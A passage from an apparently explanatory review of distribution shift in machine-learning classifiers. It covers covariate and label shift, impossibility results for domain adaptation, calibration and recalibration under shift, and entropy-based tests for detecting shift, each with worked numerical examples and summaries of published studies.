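Weighting by inputs requires overlapping support, which means that every input that occurs in the target must also be possible in the source. Suppose 10% of the target patients had a kind of shadow that never appeared in the source. No source patient could stand in for them, so their error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the operator could narrow the overall error only to a range ten percentage points wide. Assuming covariate shift does not constrain the error on these patients, because the source has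 no P(y|x) for their inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes a similar point, that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where the supports don't match.

Weighting is also unreliable when source and target overlap little. If one of 1,000 source patients had the new kind of shadow and 20% of target patients did, that patient would get a weight of 200, and a fifth of the estimate would depend on whether the classifier was right about one person. Weighting by whole images is worse, since practically no image occurs twice. Garg and colleagues note that one can instead weight by a summary of the image, provided the summary contains everything in the image that bears on the label and the relation between summary and label does not change.

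Label shift has a different requirement: the classes must produce different inputs. The operator found π = 0.8 by comparing the share of patients the classifier flagged, 76%, with the shares it flags among the sick (90%) and the healthy (20%):

π = (0.76 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2)

If the classifier flagged sick and healthy patients equally often, the denominator would be zero and the flagged share would be the same for any π. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, uses the term weak identification for a similar situation, in which the target inputs determine the answer in principle but very different shifts produce inputs that are hard to tell apart with the available samples. For example, if the classifier flagged 52% of the sick and 48% of the healthy, the denominator would be 0.04, and a sampling error of one percentage point in the flagged share would change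 the estimate of π by 25 points.

Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. If 95% of target patients had the shadow, the formula would give π = 1.07, which is impossible, so something other than the class frequencies must have changed. Covariate shift with overlapping support does not restrict how often each input occurs in the target data, so unlabelled data can never refute it. If 76% of target patients had the shadow, the data would be consistent with both assumptions.

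The choice between covariate shift and label shift therefore has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when we believe that the inputs cause the label. When a disease causes a shadow on a scan, the label causes the input, which favours label shift if only the frequency of the disease has changed.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the error that a wrong choice causes. Their classifier predicted which customers would leave a music streaming service, partly from how active they were. They lowered recorded activity in two ways, by including more customers who really were less active and by imitating a database fault that set activity to zero for a random half of the customers. They then estimated the classifier's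 F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers it finds with the share of its predicted leavers who do leave. Besides importance weighting, they tried optimal transport, which matches each target input to a labelled source example and assumes that the shift changed the inputs but not the labels. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated F1 score.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
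|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was nearly exact for the real change in behaviour, but for the fault it was worse than assuming no change. Under the fault, many customers with a recorded activity of zero were still active and unlikely to leave, so a zero no longer meant the same thing. When both changes happened together, assuming no change did better than both methods.

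A new scanner can resemble the database fault because it changes the record but not the patient. Suppose the target hospital has the same mix of patients as the source, but its scanner adds a false shadow to 47% of the X-rays that would otherwise have none. Then 76% of X-rays again show a shadow, and mean entropy is again 0.444. But the error is 31%, because the classifier flags 287 of the 500 healthy patients as sick.

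### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

An older set of results concerns a more ambitious goal, which is to learn a good classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that researchers had used to justify this:

- covariate shift;
- similar input distributions, as measured by the largest difference in probability that source and target give to any region on which two of the candidate classifiers disagree;
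- low joint error, meaning that some candidate classifier does well on both source and target.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and low joint error together are enough for learning. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either assumption. When covariate shift is combined with only one of them, there are source and target distributions on which any learning algorithm can fail. However large the samples, some labelling of the target gives the algorithm an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

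Their example for similar inputs uses points on a line between 0 and 1. The source inputs are the odd multiples of a small number ξ and all have label 0. The target inputs are the even multiples and all have label 1. When ξ is small, every interval contains nearly the same share of each set, so the input distributions count as similar. The covariate shift assumption also holds, but only trivially, because no point belongs to both sets. A learner that has seen only source points labelled 0 will reasonably predict 0 for the target points, and it will be wrong on all of them.

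The proof uses two possible targets with the same inputs, but one labels every even point 1 and the other labels them all 0. The learner gets the same data either way, so it outputs the same classifier. Each prediction is right for one target and wrong for the other, so the classifier's two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more.

The disjoint points do not meet Garg and colleagues' requirement of overlapping support, but the difficulty remains even when the supports overlap. Ben-David and colleagues note that each even point can be given some tiny probability in the source, which makes the labels identifiable with unlimited data. This guarantee is of limited practical use, because a learner with a realistic sample will almost never have seen a labelled even point.

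The same ambiguity affects re-weighting the training data. In one version of a second pair of examples, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and label 1 again above 0.9. Target inputs all lie above 0.9. The only allowed classifiers predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies source inputs above 0.9, while re-weighting towards the target moves it up to 1. The training data are the same whether the target labels agree with the source or concept shift has turned them into 0. Re-weighting cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero in the first case, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the second.

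Unlabelled target data can still be useful. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed for domain adaptation grows without bound as the set of possible inputs grows. But they also found settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled target inputs, so the learner needs no more labelled examples than in ordinary learning.

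### The reply that real shifts are not adversarial

The proofs choose the target labels to defeat the method, and hospitals do not. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, built a method on this reply. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original one on source inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The true labels are fixed and nobody picked them to make the classifier look bad, so the critic should be at least as hostile as the truth. The target error should then be no more than

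source error + (critic's disagreement on target − critic's disagreement on source)

plus an allowance for sampling. For instance, with a source error of 15% and a critic that disagrees on 5% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, the bound is 40%. The critic has to be simple, for example a linear function of the network's internal features. An unrestricted critic could disagree on every target input, and the bound would usually be worthless. Across a range of image benchmarks, the bound held in almost every case.

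Rosenfeld and Garg state that the bound rests on an assumption about the true labels. From source to target, the classifier's disagreement with them must not increase by more than its disagreement with the best simple critic. The label-noise example violates this assumption. Its source and target inputs have the same distribution, so every critic disagrees with the classifier equally often on both, and the difference is zero. Apart from the sampling allowance, the bound then equals the source error of 0%, while the true target error is 30%. The noise was random rather than chosen to defeat the classifier, so the absence of an adversary is not enough for the bound to hold, and the shift must also be detectable in the inputs.

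Other methods also rest on assumptions, even if unstated. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that using an estimator because it worked on past shifts amounts to assuming that whatever made it work will hold for the next one. Some caution is warranted because they found that earlier estimators were accurate on average but usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as the true accuracy fell. Average Thresholded Confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed alongside their impossibility result, was off by about 4 percentage points on one set of photographs and by 11 when the target contained subgroups missing from the training data.

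The reply is more plausible in some fields than in others. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), changes in P(y|x) are common in tabular data, often because the table lacks a variable that matters. Fraud detection does involve an adversary. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that fraudsters can design transactions to fall within the range a classifier already treats as normal. The paper's label-free monitor detected none of the simulated concept shifts that left the inputs unchanged.

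An operator who finds covariate shift plausible but not certain can assume a weaker version of it. Suppose the radiologists at the target hospital believe that the chance of disease, both with and without the shadow, is within five percentage points of its source value. The chance of an error at each input is then also within five points of its source value, so the target error lies between 11.5% and 21.5%. More unlabelled X-rays would not narrow this range, because its width comes entirely from the radiologists' judgement.

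## How calibration changes under shift, and recalibrating without target labels

An operator without target labels cannot check whether a classifier is still calibrated, but researchers can on benchmarks whose shifted inputs are labelled. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues used such benchmarks for an early large comparison of how different methods behave as shift increases.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues compared a standard network against temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. They also tried applying dropout or SVI only to the last layer.

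For images, they distorted photographs from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using 16 types of distortion at five intensities each. For text, they trained models on messages from ten internet newsgroups and tested them on messages from ten others and on sentences from an unrelated collection. For advertising, they used 37 million records of whether somebody clicked on an advertisement, and replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones to roughly imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

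Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse with shift for every method, and good calibration on source data usually did not carry over. The procedure for temperature scaling helps explain why:

1. Hold back some labelled source inputs from training and compute their logits.
2. For a candidate temperature T, divide the logits by T, apply the softmax, and note the probability p that each input's correct class receives.
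3. Choose the T with the lowest average of −ln p, which is called the negative log-likelihood.
4. Use this T for all later inputs, including those from the target.

Suppose a two-class classifier always produces logits that differ by 3, so its confidence is always 0.95, but it is right on only 80% of source images. The negative log-likelihood is lowest when confidence equals 0.80, which requires a temperature T such that 3/T = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, or T = 2.16. On the target, the logits still differ by 3, but accuracy is 60%. With the same temperature, mean entropy remains 0.50 nats and confidence remains 0.80, which is 20 percentage points too high. Calibrating the classifier on the target would require T = 3/ln(0.6/0.4) = 7.4, which the operator cannot compute without knowing the target accuracy.

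Temperature scaling still helps in this example, because the gap would have been 35 points without it. Ovadia and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Temperature scaling clearly improved on the standard network, but its ECE rose as the distortions became stronger, and ensembles and dropout tended to do better. On the advertising data under shift, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no scaling. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

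Ensembles did best on most tasks, and most of the benefit came from the first five members. Networks with twice as many filters did not show the same benefit, so the ensemble's greater size does not explain it. An ensemble can respond to shift without labels because its members may disagree about an unfamiliar input, and averaging their probabilities then lowers confidence. In the newsgroup experiment, only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on messages from the other ten groups, while temperature scaling hardly raised it.

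Two exceptions were SVI, which did best on handwritten digits but was difficult to train on larger problems, and dropout, which overtook ensembles on the advertising data once more than 60% of the categorical entries were random. Ensembles also became less calibrated as the shift increased, but more slowly than the other methods.

### When calibration survives a shift

Shift doesn't always damage calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derived the exact condition under which calibration carries over under covariate shift. Among inputs that receive the same output probabilities, the average true probability of each class must be the same in the target as in the source. The input distribution can change a great deal without violating this condition.

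The chest X-ray example from the previous section meets the condition. Every patient with the shadow gets a confidence of 0.818, and under covariate shift 81.8% of those predictions are right in both hospitals. The target hospital has more such patients, which raises mean entropy and the error rate, but the classifier remains perfectly calibrated.

Real classifiers often give the same confidence to inputs that are not equally reliable. Suppose a two-class classifier has a confidence of 0.90 on a set of source images. Of these, 90% are sharp and it classifies 94% of them correctly, while 10% are blurred and it classifies 54% of them correctly. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90, so it is calibrated on this set. If half of the target images with this confidence are blurred, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.74. Only the proportion of blurred images has changed, so this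 is still a covariate shift. Confidence and entropy stay the same because the classifier is equally confident on these sharp and blurred images.

The condition preserves bad calibration as well as good. In an example by Dong and colleagues, the input is a number x, the classifier's probability for class 1 is 1 − 0.25x², and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. Source inputs centre on −0.5 and target inputs on 0.5. At both x = −1 and x = 1, the classifier outputs 0.75, but the true probability is 0.5. The target distribution is the mirror image of the source, so the two have the same calibration error and the same distribution of entropies.

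### Newer models and underconfidence

The networks behind the 2019 results tended to be overconfident even on source data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image classifiers (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling largely corrected the underconfidence, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

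The two generations also responded differently to shift. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, the newer models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. On distorted images, the newer models' accuracy and ECE both fell with each increase in severity.

ECE can fall under shift even when confidence does not follow accuracy down. Hekler and colleagues explain that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations of models. The newer models were underconfident before the shift, so this moved them towards calibration. The invented figures below show how this can happen. The last two rows assume that recalibrating the model on the source adds nine points to its mean confidence everywhere.

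| | Source | Mild shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 75% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 77% | 74% | 70% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −9 | −1 | +10 |
| Mean confidence after recalibration | 86% | 83% | 79% |
| Confidence minus accuracy after recalibration | 0 | +8 | +19 |

Under the mild shift, accuracy falls by 11 points and mean confidence by only 3. Because the classifier starts out underconfident, this shrinks the gap between them from 9 points to 1. An operator watching only confidence would see little sign that the error rate has risen from 14% to 25%. Under the strong shift, the classifier becomes overconfident.

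Recalibrating on the source worsens the classifier's calibration on both targets in this example, because it removes the underconfidence that was offsetting the effect of the shift. EVA showed this pattern. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and worsened its calibration even on ImageNet-V2. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them. ResNet and the Vision Transformer improved on both sets.

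The fitted temperature gives the operator some warning. An overconfident classifier gets a temperature above 1, and if shift makes it more overconfident, the source temperature still lowers its confidence, which is at least the right direction. An underconfident classifier gets a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence. This helps on the target only if the classifier is still underconfident there, as ConvNeXt apparently was on ImageNet-V2.

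More flexible calibration methods did not fix calibration under shift. Isotonic regression and splines, which fit a curve from confidence to accuracy, beat temperature scaling, which fits a single number, on source photographs. Their advantage shrank as the distortions became stronger, and at the highest severity they did worse than temperature scaling for the Vision Transformer.

### Calibrating for natural shifts

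Artificial distortions may not represent the differences between real hospitals or cameras, so Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration on natural shifts in eight classification tasks, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains and wildlife photographs from different places. They trained 420 models and compared combinations of training and calibration methods. Their results support the following procedure.

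The first step, if possible, is to take a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large and varied image collection, and fine-tune it on the labelled source images. Classifiers built this way were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever calibration method followed. A comparison of models of different sizes indicated that the benefit came from the earlier training, not the number of weights.

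The next step depends on whether the operator uses one model or several. For a single model, the most consistent method was temperature scaling with some unrelated images in the calibration set:

1. Take the labelled source images set aside for calibration, for example 1,000 images of blood cells.
2. Add about 10% as many images that have nothing to do with the task. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for all eight tasks, including the medical ones.
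3. Give each added image a label spread evenly over the classes, such as 0.2 for each of five cell types.
4. Fit the temperature on the combined set.

The evenly spread labels penalise confident predictions on the unrelated images, which usually raises the temperature. Suppose the earlier example, where the logits differ by 3, has 1,000 source images, 800 of them classified correctly, and we add 100 texture images with the same logit difference. The best single confidence is then (800 + 50)/1,100 = 0.77 instead of 0.80, which gives T = 2.45 instead of 2.16. The classifier is still overconfident by 17 points on the target, where its accuracy is 60%, and is now underconfident by 3 points on the source. The temperature would rise further if the network gave the textures larger logit differences than it gave the source images.

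In the experiments too, better calibration on the target tended to go with worse calibration on the source on five of the eight datasets, and the unrelated images sometimes raised the source ECE substantially. A laboratory that uses the same classifier at both sites could avoid this trade-off by keeping a separate temperature for each site, since temperature scaling does not change the predicted classes.

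For an ensemble, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend calibrating each member by ordinary temperature scaling, without unrelated images, and then averaging the members' probabilities. In ensembles of three, this gave better target calibration than averaging first and scaling afterwards, but worse source calibration on several datasets. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence where the members disagree but usually raises accuracy, so an ensemble of calibrated members tends to be somewhat underconfident on the source. Scaling after averaging corrects this on the source, but also removes the underconfidence that would have helped on the target. Adding unrelated images often worsened the ensemble's calibration on both source and target. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

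More elaborate methods brought little further improvement. Energy-based calibration, which sets a temperature for each image from its energy, was no better than ordinary temperature scaling when both used the unrelated images. Density-aware calibration sets the temperature from an image's distance to the training data, measured in the network's internal representations. It helped substantially on mammograms, had little effect on many other datasets, and made some calibrators worse on tissue slides.

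Developers can also improve calibration during training, through label smoothing or entropy regularisation. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 1 and divides the remainder among the other classes. With five classes and a smoothing of 0.05, the targets are 0.96 and 0.01. Entropy regularisation rewards high predictive entropy. Among uncalibrated models trained from scratch, using both methods gave the lowest target ECE on seven of the eight datasets. On two datasets of everyday photographs, it halved the ECE of standard training. After temperature scaling or a similar correction, no training method was consistently better than the standard one, so a laboratory that can recalibrate a finished model loses little if it can't retrain it.

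### Recalibrating with unlabelled target images

The procedure above never uses the target images, so the temperature is the same whether the shift is mild or severe. Other methods use those images to adapt the correction to the target, but they have to assume something about how the domains differ.

Under covariate shift, the operator can fit the temperature on source images using importance weighting, described in the previous section. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that this requires the source to cover the target. In the example with blurred images, each blurred source image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each sharp one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted accuracy is then 74%, and a temperature of 2.1 lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.74. But the operator must estimate the weights, and Dong and colleagues note that large or unbounded weights make the method unstable.

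*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses only the classifier and unlabelled target images. It blends pairs of target images for which the classifier predicts different classes, with a weight of 0.65 on one image and 0.35 on the other. It labels each blend with the class predicted for the image with the larger weight. It then runs the classifier on the blends and fits a temperature as if these labels were real.

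The idea is that blending may change the predicted class of an image near the boundary between two classes, but not of an image far from it. If images near the boundary are also the ones the classifier tends to get wrong, the blended images will have about the same mix of right and wrong predictions as the real target data.

Hu and colleagues compared the method with alternatives on Office-Home, a dataset of artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs of 65 kinds of object. They first adapted their models to the unlabelled target, using several adaptation methods. The table gives the average ECE for three of these, ATDOC, BNM and MCC. CPCS and TransCal are importance-weighting methods, and the last row uses the true target labels for comparison.

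| Calibration | ATDOC | BNM | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.268 | 0.148 |
| Temperature from source labels | 0.077 | 0.194 | 0.080 |
| CPCS | 0.118 | 0.184 | 0.170 |
| TransCal | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.076 |
| Ensemble | 0.088 | 0.200 | 0.116 |
| PseudoCal | 0.041 | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Temperature from target labels | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

PseudoCal was the best of the methods without target labels, but its ECE with BNM was still 0.111, whereas a single well-chosen temperature could have achieved 0.022. The importance-weighting methods sometimes did worse than no calibration. PseudoCal also raised the ECE of an ATDOC model from 0.046 to 0.066 on a target of camera photographs from another dataset, where the model was already 92% accurate.

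The method depends on errors lying near class boundaries. If a new stain makes one type of blood cell look exactly like another, the classifier may be confidently wrong about all of those cells. Blending does not reveal these errors because the invented labels come from the same wrong predictions. Dong and colleagues later pointed out that the blends have to resemble the real target, and Penso (2025) found in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that existing calibration methods for adapted models often fail when the domains are far apart.

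Penso's method first estimates the target accuracy and then calibrates confidence to it. Any error in the accuracy estimate carries over to the confidence. In the example with logits that differ by 3, an estimate of 75% would give T = 2.7 and a confidence of 0.75, although the true accuracy is 60%.

Dong and colleagues instead change the training so that the model meets their condition. They add a second output layer that estimates the true class probabilities, group source and target inputs by the classifier's confidence, and penalise the difference between the average source and target estimates in each group. This avoids importance weights, but the second layer learns from source labels, so its estimates on the target may also be wrong.

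Under label shift, the operator can correct the probabilities directly. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that if a classifier is calibrated on the source, reweighting its probabilities by the change in class frequencies calibrates it on the target. In the X-ray example, the weights are 1.6 for sick and 0.4 for healthy. For a patient with the shadow, the source probabilities are 0.818 for sick and 0.182 for healthy. Multiplying them by the weights gives 1.309 and 0.073, and dividing by their sum gives a corrected probability of 0.947 for sick. This matches the proportion of patients with the shadow who are sick, 720 out of 760. For patients without the shadow, the probability of being healthy falls from 0.889 to 0.667. The correction reduces the ECE from 0.15 to zero.

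If the shift was instead a covariate shift, the original probabilities were already correct, and the same calculation would raise the ECE from zero to 0.15. The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both cases, so the operator cannot use them to tell which shift occurred. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates calibration error from unlabelled target data, but it also assumes label shift, so it would not reveal the mistake.

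### Medical and satellite images

The falling ECE that Hekler and colleagues saw in newer models did not extend to medical images. They fine-tuned ImageNet models on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin lesion photographs and retinal scans. They then distorted the skin images in 15 ways, some specific to clinical photographs, such as black corners or written characters. ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from the models' training, particularly on huge numbers of similar photographs, rather than from their network design.

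Temperature scaling was also less effective on undistorted ultrasound, X-ray and retinal images than on ImageNet, though it worked well on skin images. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which use convolutions (filters that detect local patterns), were better calibrated than the transformers on all four medical datasets.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss of calibration in satellite and aerial images. They took 16 image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features, and trained a linear classifier on top of each without changing the encoder. Eight encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five severities. The table gives the results for cloud, averaged over four classification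 datasets.

| | No cloud | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all encoders | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| ECE, satellite and aerial encoders | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ECE, everyday-photograph encoders | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Almost every model became overconfident. Scaling with a temperature fitted on 400 clear images did not help. At severity 3, it raised the ECE of the satellite and aerial encoders from 0.400 to 0.403 and that of the others from 0.241 to 0.251. Swin-Tiny, which had the lowest ECE at that severity, got worse by 0.069. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off.

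Ensembles consistently improved target calibration in the experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, but Lehmann and colleagues found that an ensemble of five lowered the ECE by 0.182 for one encoder at the highest cloud severity and raised it by 0.027 for another. The members of each Lehmann ensemble shared a frozen encoder and differed only in the linear classifier. If cloud makes the encoder's features misleading, all five classifiers receive the same misleading features, so they have less opportunity to disagree than separately trained networks.

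The findings on pretraining also appear to conflict, but they come from different comparisons. Roschewitz and colleagues compared fine-tuned foundation models with networks trained from scratch. Lehmann and colleagues mostly compared one kind of pretraining with another, and found that pretraining on satellite and aerial images gave worse calibration than pretraining on everyday photographs under every type and severity of distortion. The encoder with random filters was even worse calibrated under cloud, with an ECE of 0.65 at severity 3, which is consistent with some pretraining being better than none. Lehmann and colleagues caution that the two groups of encoders also differ in size, design and training recipe, so the training images may not be the cause. They did not test fine-tuned encoders.

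Findings on network design conflict more directly. The convolutional networks that did best on medical images had no general advantage on satellite and aerial images, where the best-calibrated encoders were transformers, Swin-Tiny under moderate to heavy cloud and a large Vision Transformer under motion blur. Source calibration did not reliably predict calibration under shift either. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by ECE on clear images and again under cloud at severity 3, and the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.07. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of the 16 on clear images and the lowest under cloud at that severity. The large Vision Transformer, however, had the lowest ECE on clear images and the second lowest under cloud.

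## Using entropy to test whether the domain has shifted

An operator needs labels to check calibration on the target, but can test whether the classifier's entropies differ between source and target without them. This comparison uses a batch of inputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a separate task, and a harder one, because it judges each input from a single observation.

In the earlier chest X-ray example, entropy depends only on whether the shadow is present, and the share of patients with the shadow rises from 55% to 76%. If the source share is known precisely, about 40 target X-rays are enough to detect the change with 80% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. A single X-ray is weak evidence of a shift, because a rule that flagged every X-ray with the shadow would flag 76% of the target patients but also 55% of the source patients. However many X-rays were tested, their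 entropy would not show whether the error rate had risen or fallen.

### Testing a batch

A basic version of the test has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on source inputs that it was not trained on and record their entropies. Training inputs are unsuitable because the network has fitted them, so their entropies tend to be too low.
2. Choose the batch size and the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of reporting a shift when there is none. A common choice is 5%.
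3. Compute the entropies of the target batch, with the same model and temperature, and measure how much they differ from the source entropies.
4. Pool the two sets of entropies, divide them at random into groups of the original sizes, and measure the difference again. Repeat this several thousand times to find out how large a difference chance alone produces.
5. Report a shift if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones.

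The simplest measure is the gap between the two means. Suppose again that a thousand images from the old scanner have a mean entropy of 0.15 nats and a thousand from the new one have a mean of 0.40. If the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.45 (also invented), the gap of 0.25 has a standard error of √(0.30²/1,000 + 0.45²/1,000) = 0.017. Chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than two standard errors, and this one is over fourteen. With only 20 new images, the standard error would be 0.10 and the gap would still be 2.5 standard errors, but with 10 images it would be 1.8, which is below two.

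Comparing mean entropies can miss a shift that makes the model more uncertain on some inputs and less uncertain on others. If every source image had an entropy of 0.2 nats, while half of the target images had 0 and the other half 0.4, the means would be equal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions instead. At each entropy value, it computes the share of inputs in each set at or below that value, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The statistic is 0.5 in this example and 0.21 for the X-rays. Either test should be two-sided, because a harmful shift can lower entropy as well as raise it.

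Repeated testing requires a correction. An operator who tests a new batch every day at the 5% level has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, even if no shift occurs (1 − 0.95³⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.17% per day and keeps the total risk at or below 5%. This makes each test less sensitive, so detecting the X-ray shift on a given day with 80% probability would take about 84 X-rays instead of 40.

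An operator also can't keep adding images to a batch and retesting until the result is significant, since this is repeated testing too. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, point out that it's hard to fix a batch size because nobody knows in advance how much data it will take to detect a given shift. They use confidence sequences, bounds that hold at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability, so the operator can test after every input.

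These calculations assume independent inputs. A hundred cell images from five patients contain much less information than a hundred images that each come from a different patient, and a test that ignores this will raise too many false alarms. Keeping each patient's images together when shuffling in step 4 reduces this problem.

### Testing outputs, features or raw inputs

An operator could compare other quantities besides entropy. In *Failing Loudly*, the main early comparison of these options, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) used handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. They added noise, rotated and moved images, removed images of one class, and made adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to mislead a classifier. They tested for a difference at the 5% level with between 10 and 10,000 target images.

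Some of their tests compared raw pixels or compressed versions of the images. Others used the classifier's output, either the full list of class probabilities or only the predicted class. For the class probabilities, they ran one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class and applied the Bonferroni correction, so with ten classes each test had a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. They also trained a domain classifier to tell source images from target images and checked whether it beat guessing on held-out images. The table gives the share of shifts that some of these tests detected.

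| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Class probabilities did best overall, and the operator already has them. The results depended heavily on the type and strength of the shift. With 100 images, the class-probability test detected 70% of the strongest rotations and movements but only 7% of cases in which images of one class were missing. Even with 10,000 images, it detected weak noise only 10% of the time.

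Rabanser and colleagues did not test entropy. Entropy reduces the class probabilities to one number, so the operator needs only one test, with no correction for the number of classes, but this loses information. Suppose a two-class classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) for 80% of patients at the source hospital and (0.1, 0.9) for the rest, and these proportions are reversed at the target hospital. Every patient's entropy is 0.325 nats at both hospitals, so an entropy test cannot detect the change, but a test on the probabilities would need only a handful of patients to do so. An operator who has the full probabilities should therefore test them as well as the entropy.

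Several of the shifts that the tests detected were harmless. In COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects taken from all sides, the source data covered one half of the viewing angles and the target data covered the other. The tests correctly detected this difference, but it did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The tests even found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticises standard monitoring because tests for a change in distribution don't measure how well the model performs, so they can be too sensitive.

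### How entropy can fall as error rises

Entropy can fall when the domain shifts, although operators often look for a rise because they assume an unfamiliar domain makes a classifier less certain. A simple model shows how entropy can fall. *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) analyses two classes with bell-shaped distributions that both move by the same amount between source and target, and derives the error of the original classifier.

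Suppose the input is a single number x. In the source domain, the negative class is centred at −1 and the positive class at +1, both with a variance of 1, and the classes are equally common. The best classifier assigns the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2x)) and predicts positive when x is above 0. It misclassifies the 15.9% of inputs that fall on the wrong side of 0.

Suppose both classes move by +3, so that their centres are at 2 and 4, while the classifier's boundary stays at 0. The classifier still labels almost every input from the positive class correctly, but 97.7% of inputs from the negative class lie above 0 and receive the wrong label. The overall error is (97.7% + 0.003%)/2 = 48.9%.

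The classifier becomes more certain about an input if the input ends up further from 0 than it started, which is true of the 84% of inputs that began above −1.5. The classifier's average entropy falls from 0.356 nats before the move to 0.090 after it. The next table includes smaller moves and, for contrast, a shift in which the two classes move towards each other.

| Centres of the classes | Error | Mean entropy (nats) |
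|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 (source) | 15.9% | 0.356 |
| 0 and 2 | 26.1% | 0.315 |
| 1 and 3 | 42.1% | 0.204 |
| 2 and 4 | 48.9% | 0.090 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.433 |

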